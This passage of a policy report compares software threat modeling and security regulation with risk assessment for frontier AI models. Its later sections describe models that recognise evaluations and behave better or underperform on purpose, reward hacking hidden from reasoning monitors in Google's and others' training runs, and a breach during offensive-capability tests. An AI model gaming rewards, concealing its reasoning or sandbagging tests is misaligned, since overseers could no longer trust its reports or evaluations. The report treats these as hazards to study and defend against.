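The second decision concerns a particular type of vehicle, and a company with excellent procedures can still fail it. The authority or its technical service examines the risk assessment and mitigations, then tests a sample of the mitigations, focusing on the highest risks, to check that the manufacturer has built what it documented. For the steering lock, a tester could send a forged speed message on a real car and see whether the lock ignores it.

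Annex 5 of the regulation, consolidated in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), also lists threats. Part A groups them under headings such as the manufacturer's servers, communication channels, software updates and human error, and gives examples of attacks. Parts B and C list mitigations for the vehicle and for systems outside it. A manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A and any other relevant risk. It must apply the listed mitigations, or find another where a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. For type approvals first issued before July 2024, a manufacturer may also depart from a listed measure that it finds technically infeasible, but it must use another appropriate one and give the authority its assessment, according to the text in GlobalAutoRegs.

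The annex lists update servers, so a manufacturer cannot ignore them just because nobody on its team thought of them. For dangers outside the list, the authority still depends largely on the manufacturer's own analysis.

### How experts work in practice

A regulator sees the finished document but not how the experts arrived at it. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) observed 12 security experts who worked for or advised medical device makers. Companies would not share real threat models, so the researchers made up three devices, an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer, based on products with known flaws. Each expert reviewed diagrams of two devices, thinking aloud for up to 30 minutes about each, for a total of 24 reviews.

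The expert went through the components in order in only 6 reviews, and through connected pairs in one. In another 6, the expert followed a use case, such as the path of a surgeon's hand movement from the controls to the robot. In the remaining 11, the expert mixed these approaches or followed no clear order. Half the experts changed their approach between the two devices. All 12 confirmed that they work in this ad hoc way in their jobs, and one complained that formal methods kept them from following up promising ideas.

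Use cases help because some failures occur between components. One expert wanted to be sure a one-millimetre movement could not become a centimetre anywhere between the surgeon and the robot. Someone who checks each part separately could miss such an error, so the FDA has good reason to ask for use case views as well as an overall diagram.

Experts also often started with a mitigation and never named the threat. Only five mentioned elevation of privilege, but all 12 proposed limits on what each user may do. A reviewer who searched their notes for STRIDE categories would therefore underestimate the experts. But none of them checked a finished threat model for omissions, and only two raised the possibility of harm to many patients at once. That second gap is the study's best argument for a mandatory multi-patient view, since even experienced people may not think of that danger unprompted. Thompson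 and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the threat models, so they can't say whether the ad hoc approach finds more threats than a strict one.

The experts found it hardest to connect security with patient safety. Encryption can delay commands to a surgical robot, and strong authentication can drain an implant's battery. One expert noted that a completely insecure device can still be safe if it never touches a patient and someone double-checks every decision. The most experienced participant could not think about safety and security at the same time and had to switch between them. Six wanted to combine the two kinds of analysis, but none of the experts knew of a suitable method.

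The FDA asks manufacturers to assess safety and security risks separately, because safety engineers work with probabilities and security experts with exploitability. It also asks them to document how they transfer risks from the security assessment to the safety one, the step these experts found hardest. One expert used a spreadsheet to judge safety risks quickly without fully understanding the safety analysis behind it. Carmakers have a partial solution, since ISO/SAE 21434 takes its safety impact ratings from ISO 26262, the standard their safety engineers already use.

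The last interview took place in July 2023, four months after section 524B took effect, so the study offers little evidence about what the law changed. Counting reported flaws before and after would not settle that either, because the law requires manufacturers to have procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities, and reports could rise while devices become safer. A better test would compare devices from before and after March 2023 on three measures the FDA recommends that manufacturers track: the share of known vulnerabilities they have fixed, how long each fix takes, and how long it takes to reach devices in use.

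### The EU's rules for AI models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to producing something close to a threat model. They write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, build a risk model from the scenarios using at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimates can be in words, so a developer could describe how easily someone could carry out a scenario, as a device maker does, instead of giving a percentage. Developers report the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires all these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

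Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The FDA and the vehicle authorities can withhold approval, so the manufacturer has to resolve their doubts before it earns anything from the product.

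They can make that decision partly because the manufacturer has declared what the product is for. The ankle monitor collects readings for a doctor and isn't meant to warn of a stroke in progress, so a reviewer can accept an upload that arrives a day late, but not one that someone has altered. The FDA's guidance also covers devices that contain AI, and it is easy to apply to an algorithm that predicts strokes. But a model that answers questions on any subject has no declared use from which a regulator could judge which failures matter.

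Device regulators can also say which changes call for a new analysis. The FDA wants full documentation if a manufacturer changes the encryption or adds a new kind of connection, and much less if it changes the sterilisation method. It treats a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. Training an AI model further fits that description, but it can remove the model's refusals or add a dangerous ability. An AI regulator that copied the FDA's rule would therefore exempt some of the changes it most needs to examine.

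Finally, the Code specifies four broad systemic risks but has no counterpart to Annex 5, which gives examples of attacks and matching mitigations. The AI Office could write a Part A for a well-studied danger such as biological weapons, listing the steps at which a model might help. Parts B and C, which list the mitigations, would be harder to write. A vehicle authority can list message authentication because engineers know how to build it and a tester can try to defeat it on a real car. For an AI model, the obvious mitigations would be refusals and filters, but how often these fail depends on the attacker. A tester also can't safely carry out the rest of the attack to see whether they prevented the harm.

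## Did threat modeling and security review make software safer?

The evidence that threat modeling prevents attacks is limited, although regulators now send products back over poor threat models. After Microsoft adopted threat modeling and security review, people reported far fewer serious flaws in its software, but the company adopted many other measures at the same time. The best field study traced blocked attacks to threat modeling, but it covered only one organisation and had no comparison group. Most other studies describe how people practise threat modeling rather than what it achieves.

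### Microsoft's figures

Microsoft issues a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw in a released product. In 2004, Microsoft compared the number of bulletins before and after its new security work. For Windows, it counted only bulletins rated critical or important.

| Comparison | Period | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days of each | 40 | 9 | 78% |
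| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | 7 | 1 | 86% |

IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, also did well. Lipner and Howard reported one bulletin for it in two years, and that one concerned a component that is not installed by default.

Chance could explain the Exchange result, because if eight bulletins were equally likely to fall on either side of the update, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would happen about 7 percent of the time. It can't plausibly explain the drop from 40 to 9. The improvement in SQL Server also lasted. Webb (2008), citing figures from Jeff Jones, reported that by April 2008 SQL Server 2000 had gone more than four years without a bulletin and SQL Server 2005 had never had one. The run ended later that year, when Microsoft's *Security Bulletin*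 listed a flaw in a SQL Server 2000 component.

A low count can have two causes:

reported flaws = existing flaws × share that someone finds

Windows Server 2003 could have had only 9 reports because it had fewer flaws or because people found a smaller share of them. Suppose Windows 2000 had 400 serious flaws and people found a tenth of them in 320 days. Windows Server 2003 could then have had 90 flaws, of which people again found a tenth, or 400, of which they found about 2 percent. With SQL Server and Exchange, researchers were searching the same product a second time, after others had found the easiest flaws. Bulletins also fell across the company, from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. SQL Server and Exchange might therefore have had fewer bulletins even without the new security work, though that work may explain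 part of the general decline.

The Windows comparison also depends on ratings that Microsoft assigned. Microsoft had no "important" rating when it released Windows 2000, so it later re-rated the old bulletins. After critics questioned the comparison, the company replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had applied the same rules to both products. Even under the same rules, a lower rating could exclude a flaw from the count while it was still in the code. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Server 2003 Gets First Patch* (2003) describes a flaw that Microsoft rated moderate on the new system instead of critical. Customers benefit when a flaw does less damage, but a lower rating doesn't mean that programmers made fewer mistakes.

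The size of the improvement depends on the period and the method of counting. The 78 percent fall was in bulletins over 320 days. Howard later told Microsoft's press office that Windows Server 2003 had 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000.

### Which measure deserves the credit?

Even if all of the improvement was real, we can't tell from the figures how much came from threat modeling. Microsoft said it had spent $200 million on the security review of Windows Server 2003, and it delayed the release by about a year. Developers took security training and searched the code for flaws. Microsoft also switched off features, improved its compilers (the programs that turn source code into software) and tested the products by attacking them. To isolate the effect of threat modeling, it would have needed similar products that received everything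 except threat modeling.

In 2005, Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims even for the SDL as a whole, although they found the results encouraging. By 2012 Lipner was more confident, saying in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the company had made a significant difference to the security of its software.

Microsoft's central security team nevertheless ranked threat modeling first among the parts of the SDL, which Lipner and Howard presented as the team's opinion. They argued that bug counts understate the value of threat modeling because much of its benefit comes from preventing flaws before programmers create them. That argument is reasonable, but it also means that bug counts cannot disprove the ranking. A flaw that nobody created leaves no record, whether a threat model prevented it or the programmer would never have made the mistake.

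One of Microsoft's checks partly avoids this problem. When outsiders reported flaws in older versions of Windows, the company looked at whether changes already planned for Windows XP Service Pack 2 would block them. The changes eliminated a significant number of the flaws. The outsiders didn't know about the unpublished changes, so they couldn't have chosen flaws that suited Microsoft. But Lipner and Howard gave no figures and didn't say which changes had come from threat models.

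### A field study in New York

The strongest study of threat modeling in a working organisation took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, followed 25 of its staff, about 37 percent of the workforce, from June to November 2017. None of the 25 had used a threat modeling method before.

The researchers taught them a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. The analyst states an objective and identifies the one asset on which everything else depends. The analyst then works out what that asset needs, what could take those things away, and how to prevent that loss. The photo company might choose its picture store, note that the store needs trustworthy administrator accounts, and plan for the theft of an administrator's password.

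Each participant had an hour of group training and then an hour alone with a researcher to apply the method to their own job. Participants took an average of 37 minutes to finish a defence plan and proposed 147 measures in total. They said 33 percent of these were new, 31 percent improved on existing defences, and the rest were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats identified in them, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

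Within a week, six participants had turned a meeting-room wall into a board for tracking urgent repairs. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 participants said they had used at least one of their measures. Stevens and colleagues then examined three of the new defences using 120 days of records.

| New defence | Result |
|---|---|
| A second login step for 80 accounts | It stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges |
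| 1,331 sensors on computers that staff had not been monitoring | Staff detected and responded to 541 intrusion attempts, of which 59 were critical and 135 high in severity |
| A 24-hour trial in which outside researchers looked for flaws | They found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which staff then fixed |

These results are more convincing than Microsoft's in one respect, because a reader can trace each from a person's analysis to a defence and then to an attack. Stevens and colleagues also mixed an invented plan in with the real ones to check that the two leaders were paying attention, and the leaders rejected it.

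Still, the researchers could not run a comparative experiment in a working environment, so nobody knows what the staff would have done without the training. A second login step is standard advice, and a consultant with an ordinary checklist might have recommended it too. Stevens and colleagues reply that the organisation already followed the relevant standards and had not adopted these measures. That shows the staff needed prompting, but an afternoon spent discussing weaknesses without any method might have been enough. The 541 attempts are also hard to interpret, because sensors on any large group of unmonitored computers would probably detect something, and some of the attempts may have been repeat infections of computers already compromised.

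The participants were volunteers, and their own leaders graded the plans. The method also has a different purpose from STRIDE. New York's staff were defending systems already in use, so the study provides little evidence about whether reviewing a design before programmers build it makes the product safer.

### What teams do in practice

In New York, the staff acted on their analysis and managers tracked the repairs, which is less common elsewhere. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations, including banks, transport companies and public bodies. The practitioners agreed that teams should start threat modeling early and repeat it, but it was mostly a one-time activity. Security teams were often busy with a backlog of risky applications already running, in which a serious design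 flaw may be very hard to repair. Development teams usually decided for themselves whether to act on the results, except when problems were severe.

Most of the organisations avoided making threat modeling compulsory because their security staff feared developers would treat it as a formality. One interviewee worried that people facing compliance requirements would "just not write stuff down anymore". A regulator that demands threat models risks the same response, and so does an AI developer whose staff know outsiders will read their risk assessments.

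The Dutch practitioners valued threat modeling partly because it taught developers to think about security. Some also credited it with preventing attacks, including a ransomware attack that one organisation avoided because of an analysis it had done while buying a system. But they could not measure its overall effect, and one called its value "an article of faith". Their account may be too favourable, because most of them promoted threat modeling within their organisations and the study included nobody who had tried it and given it up.

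Researchers in Norway found similar difficulties in agile teams, which build software in short cycles. According to Tuma and Mbaka, a 2018 case study by Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues identified 21 challenges in using Microsoft's method across five projects at one company. Bernsmed and Jaatun interviewed staff at four Norwegian organisations in 2019. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that the staff described obstacles to adopting threat modeling but agreed that it leads to a more secure product. Their agreement is some evidence that it does, but they may be unaware of how much they miss, as the students in the STRIDE experiments seemed to be.

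Surveys can make threat modeling look more systematic than it is. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, 88 percent of respondents said their company's approach included STRIDE, but the survey came from a community of threat modeling enthusiasts. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) found that threat modeling was widespread but usually much less systematic than STRIDE.

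Open-source developers are even less systematic. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, interviewed 25 of them, and almost all worked ad hoc. Some went through a mental list of common threats when a change seemed risky. Others applied standard defences without first identifying a threat. Many were volunteers with little time and no security expert to ask, and they expected a formal document to go out of date as soon as the code changed. The researchers mainly sought developers of security-related projects, so open-source developers in general probably do even less.

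Kaur and colleagues also made a rough comparison of results by counting known vulnerabilities in 32 of the participants' projects. The three whose developers used a more structured process had 0, 2 and 95. Most of the projects with ad hoc practices had 0 or 1, though some had more than 30. This sample doesn't support the expectation that structured threat modeling leads to fewer known vulnerabilities, but the projects differed too much in size and purpose for the figures to show that structure is useless.

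### The flaws that AI found in 2026

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The company had introduced threat modeling, code review and the Final Security Review more than twenty years earlier. The October total is part of the industry-wide surge in flaws found with AI.

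The surge mostly reflects the second factor in the formula, the share of flaws that someone finds. The tools became better at finding mistakes, including ones that earlier reviewers had missed, while Microsoft's programmers did not become many times worse. This makes the old figures a weaker measure of security. IIS 6 had one bulletin in two years, which meant that people had found little with the methods of 2005, but nobody could tell how many flaws remained.

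It is weaker evidence against threat modeling, because many security flaws are coding errors. On the photo site, a plan with no permission check has a design flaw, which a threat model should reveal. Forgetting to apply a planned check to thumbnails is a coding error, and someone has to examine or test the code to find it. The total of 1,400 doesn't separate design flaws from coding errors. Lipner and Howard didn't expect their process to remove every coding error either, and wrote that finding all remaining vulnerabilities in the final review would be infeasible.

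Good design should also limit the harm from errors that reviewers miss. If the photo company isolates its image processor, an attacker who exploits a flaw there can't reach the accounts. To judge the earlier reviews fairly, Microsoft could sort the 2026 flaws by cause and by the age of the code, then check each one against the product's threat model. A design flaw missing from the model would count against the analysis, while one that the team had listed but never fixed would count against the follow-up. For a coding error, Microsoft could check whether the design limited the damage.

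### A better test

A large company could find out what threat modeling adds by introducing it to some teams before others. The Dutch security teams already had too little time to help everyone, so a lottery among teams with similar products would be a fair way to decide who goes first. Both groups would keep their training, code scanners and release reviews. The waiting teams would spend the same number of hours on an unstructured security discussion, so the company could tell whether any benefit comes from the method or just from paying attention to security.

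Testers who didn't know which teams had used threat modeling would then attack the finished products. They could also run the same AI tool on each product with the same amount of computing power, which would hold the search effort roughly constant, unlike in bulletin counts. The main result would be the number of serious design flaws, but researchers would also record the cost of repairs and later attacks.

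The number of teams needed depends on how large the effect is. Suppose products normally have four serious design flaws that the testers can find, and threat modeling prevents one of them. If the counts vary only by chance, the trial needs about

7.84 × (4 + 3) / (4 − 3)² ≈ 55 teams in each group

to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If threat modeling prevents two of the four, 12 teams in each group are enough. Real products vary more than this, so both figures are minimums. A company with several hundred teams could still run such a trial, but a single organisation with 25 participants could not.

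AI developers have the same gap in their evidence and fewer ways to close it. A system card can describe a model's dangers accurately without making anyone safer. Developers can point to decisions that followed an assessment, such as OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra, and those decisions matter more than the length of the document. But they can't count prevented catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 without risk assessments and 1 in 200 with them. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 95 percent without assessments and 98 percent with them, so five such years would provide almost no evidence about whether the assessments work.

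There are also too few leading AI developers for a randomized trial. Far more companies connect AI agents to their own systems, and researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a large group of them to write a threat model first, then have the same testers attack every agent. This would show whether threat modeling makes agents harder to hijack. To test whether a biological weapons risk assessment improves safeguards, a developer could let one group of safeguard designers read it and give another group only the model and the same working time. Testers could then send harmless substitutes for dangerous requests and measure which group's safeguards let more through.

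## Can review before building work when abilities appear only after training?

Software reviewers can examine a design, such as the plan for the photo site, before anyone writes the code. An AI developer also writes a plan before training a model, but the plan doesn't list the abilities the model will have, so nobody can review those yet. Reviewers can still examine how the developer intends to train, test and contain the model. In October 2026, Google reported a training fault that such a review might have caught.

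### Is an early fix cheaper?

In its current guidance, Microsoft calls security added during design "much cheaper and less risky" than security added later, but gives no figures. For example, if a reviewer objects to the photo site's numbered web addresses while the site is still a plan, someone only has to rewrite a paragraph. If the reviewer objects a year after launch, the company has to change the code for pictures, thumbnails and albums, and members' saved links may stop working.

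Writers who give figures often use the ratios 1 : 6.5 : 15 : 60–100 for the cost of correcting an error found during design, just before testing, during testing and after release. *Rubric*, a public note on the origin of these ratios, traces them to 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to Computer Things (2021), a newsletter on software engineering, Laurent Bossavit searched for this institute and found that, if it existed, it was an internal training programme. Nobody has found data behind the numbers. *Diseased disciplines* describes another popular chart, whose claim people had reversed when copying it. In an earlier article, the chart's author admitted that the study hadn't accurately recorded repair times and had borrowed averages from other studies.

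Better measurements disagree about how much harder issues become to fix over time. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found nine sources based on real projects, four of them from large systems of the 1970s. Some reported steep increases for later fixes, but at one NASA centre certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Menzies and colleagues then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in effort when teams fixed issues later.

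That is the largest study of the question, but it has two weaknesses here. First, all 171 teams used the same development method, promoted by the employer of two of the authors. If the method made teams unusually careful early on, it could have kept late repairs quick, though Menzies and colleagues argue that it mostly records what teams do. Second, the study covered defects of every kind, while a design review looks for design problems, such as two features that interfere with each other. Computer Things tentatively concludes that the bugs that take longest to fix tend to be design problems.

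ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that early review costs money too. Suppose a review of the photo site takes 40 hours and finds two flaws that take 2 hours each to correct on paper. The total is 44 hours, so the review saves working time only if each flaw would otherwise take more than 22 hours to fix. A late repair would take 2.5 hours at NASA's ratio and 120 hours at the ratio of 60.

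This calculation leaves out the harm to members whose private pictures strangers could see in the meantime. For security, that harm is a better argument for early review than the cost of repairs, and it doesn't depend on the 1981 course notes. The argument also applies to AI, where the harm from discovering a problem late could be much greater than the cost of fixing it.

### What a training plan leaves open

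A training plan specifies the data, the computing power, the model's structure and the objective. In the first stage, pretraining, the objective is to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, which might reward a correct proof or a working program.

Such a plan has no entry for an ability like troubleshooting virology experiments. The reason, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), is that AI developers are mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor, instead of designing something from scratch. They can steer the result, for example by adding programming data and rewarding working code. But a model that becomes a better programmer this way may also become better at finding flaws in other people's software, even if no one planned it.

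Developers can forecast how well the model will predict text. The usual measure is loss, also called log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a text the model hasn't seen, and average:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of each actual token)

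If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, that token contributes 0.69. A probability of 0.25 contributes 1.39, so lower is better.

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power. In their experiments, loss was roughly proportional to compute^(−0.05), so ten times the computing power lowered it by about 11 percent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But this forecast is of general strength, and an assessor needs to know about particular abilities.

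### From loss to particular abilities

Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether a model's abilities can be predicted before it is trained. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, including arithmetic, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

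Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 8 to 33 to 77 percent. Scoring each digit separately would have shown gradual progress.

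This reply makes forecasting look more feasible, but it doesn't remove the danger of a sudden change. Many harmful projects succeed only if every step does. With 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 97 percent raises the chance of completing the project from 12 to 54 percent. Before training a larger model, developers could look for early signs by measuring how often smaller models succeed at each step. But they would have to know in advance which steps matter, and the extrapolation would hold only if they trained the larger model in much the same way.

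OpenAI's loss figures, published in November 2026, show only a loose connection between loss and abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the probability the models gave to the right token, as a geometric average, rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent. Nothing about the last increase indicates mathematical ability. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but an assessor can't determine what to test from a forecast in that form.

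Even the loss trend changed abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A reviewer who extended the old line for nine months would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, but the new rate gives a fall of almost 0.12.

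The jump may have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, people inside the company could have foreseen some of the jump. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. On either account, the curve for one training method is a poor guide to results once the developer changes the method.

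Pretraining loss also doesn't capture what later training stages add. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research institute, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. In the best fit to the data, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, jumped once and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models.

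In 2026 the two kinds of measure diverged in the other direction, when the trend in loss broke but the trends in two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Experts are still working out why their measures disagree even after training, so a review before training can't rely on any one of them to predict a dangerous ability.

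### What tests of a finished model can miss

If assessors can't predict an ability, they have to test for it once the model exists. The result depends on how well they draw the ability out. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers chose poor instructions, gave it too little time or left out a useful tool. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) said it lacked high confidence in its attempts to elicit the relevant abilities. A low score therefore shows the least a model can do, and it may be capable of much more.

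The model being tested can also affect the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems typically recognize when someone is testing them, and that they can and do behave better during the test. This is most serious for tests of what a model chooses to do, but METR warns that capable models may also hold back on tests of what they can do. OpenAI found that its models had begun to reason more about feedback and oversight in capability tests as well as alignment tests. This reasoning is harmless in itself, but a model would need it to underperform on purpose.

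Some tests stop working as models improve. By February 2026, the best models were near the limit of what METR's set of software tasks could measure, so the set could barely distinguish them from stronger ones. METR's randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers probably understated the benefit, because some developers didn't want to work without AI and either refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected it to help with. A study of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory could have the same problem if the people who would gain most are unwilling to join a group that works without AI.

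A good test result can also go out of date when the developer or an integrator trains the model further or gives it new tools. Microsoft acknowledges that such changes outpace its traditional reviews and leave less time to observe long-term effects.

### The comparison with penetration testing

Software companies have long used a similar late test, the penetration test, in which skilled people try to break into a nearly finished product. Lipner and Howard reported Microsoft's conclusion that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". The company found threat modeling, code review, automated tools and fuzz testing much more thorough at preventing or removing flaws. It kept penetration tests in the Final Security Review to judge whether a product was ready, and if many attacks succeeded, the team returned to earlier phases.

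Capability assessment has the same limits. Assessors can try only some tasks in the time they have, and their tests don't make the model safer. Lipner and Howard warned against simply fixing what the testers found and releasing the product. A developer makes that mistake if it responds to a bad result by adding a filter for exactly the questions in the test.

But the comparison fails because Microsoft's reviewers could also read the design and the code, which let Microsoft treat penetration testing as a final gauge. Reviewers of a model would be reading billions of learned numbers, and for now nobody can inspect those and list what the model can do. Tests are therefore the best evidence of a model's abilities, even though they are incomplete, and a developer shouldn't dismiss them by quoting Microsoft. METR is exploring probes that look inside a model for signs of reasoning about being tested,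 which may eventually provide a second source of evidence.

Unlike a model's abilities, the safeguards around it, such as filters, account checks and monitoring, are largely ordinary software, which people design before they build it. Testers who try to get past these safeguards are doing a penetration test in the full sense, so Microsoft's rule applies. If they succeed easily, the developer should block the tricks they used and also ask why its design review missed the weakness.

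### Harm during the tests

Late testing can also cause damage before any decision about release, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, whereas penetration tests rarely cause such damage. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to another OpenAI report, about a breach of the company's own research infrastructure on 19 July during evaluations called ExploitGym.

To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it tools and a target, and the result is most informative if the model tries hard. They also have to decide how to contain the test before they know how capable the model is. If they base that decision on the previous model's score, containment will be weakest, relative to the model, just when its ability has jumped. The developer should therefore write a threat model for the test environment before the first test and assume that the model is considerably more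 capable than expected. This doesn't require predicting the model's abilities, because reviewers can check which networks the test machines can reach, whose passwords are stored on them, and whether someone can stop the run at night.

### What reviewers can examine before training

People design much of an AI project in advance, including the test environment. They can answer all of the questions below before training begins.

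| Part of the plan | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|
| Data | Which texts on pathogens or hacking are included, and what would the model lose without them? |
| Rewards | What does the grading program read, and can a model score well without doing the task? |
| Access | Who can copy the weights, and what can the training machines connect to? |
| Safeguards | Which monitoring will be running at the first test? |
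| Internal use | What may employees let an unfinished version do without approval? |
| Conditions for stopping | Which result pauses training, and who must agree before it resumes? |

Google's case concerns the second row. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might make a program print the expected answer instead of computing it. Developers often catch this by reading the model's written reasoning. When Google penalized shortcuts in one run, it accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts.

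Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty was the cause.

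Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and the signs in its solutions track the true number. The figures then work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a small improvement while the behaviour got worse.

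A design review could have helped because the hazard was already known. OpenAI researchers had reported in March 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. The system that calculates rewards is also ordinary software, so a team can draw it as a data-flow diagram, and a reviewer can object to any arrow from the reasoning to the grader. To catch a coding mistake, a tester can submit the same answer twice with different reasoning and check that the reward is the same.

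Catching this fault also makes later tests more trustworthy. METR used an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report*, 2025). It also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", which increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. If training had taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning, the AI review would have been much weaker evidence, and the testers could not have discovered this from the scores.

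Early review is weaker against hazards nobody has seen before. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a KL penalty, a routine setting that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point. To the researchers' surprise, models trained with the penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A reviewer would probably have approved the setting. Once the hazard is known, a developer can add a question about it to its checklist, much as Microsoft added newly discovered attacks to its threat trees.

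The last row of the first table describes a way to combine early review with late evidence. A developer can't know before training which abilities will appear, but it can decide when to test for them and how to respond to each result. If it tests ten times at even intervals during training, and the tests can detect the ability, it should learn that a model has crossed a threshold within a tenth of the run after the crossing. Writing down the responses beforehand also keeps the developer from having to set a standard for a model it has already trained, as OpenAI had to with Astra.

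Pachocki has proposed such conditions for the whole industry. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss suits this purpose because developers can measure it continuously and forecast it better than most abilities. But Kaplan points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. A stopping rule based on loss would therefore need ability tests throughout the later stages of training, including the stage in which Google's misplaced penalty caused harm.

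## What would a software-style threat record for an AI capability contain?

A threat record for an AI capability would contain nearly everything in the photo company's threat model, plus a field that software engineers don't need: a comparison of what people can do with and without the AI model. The test and its result are the hardest fields to fill in. In the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology, the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. But the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled that number, and those models are now more than a year old.

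### A worked record

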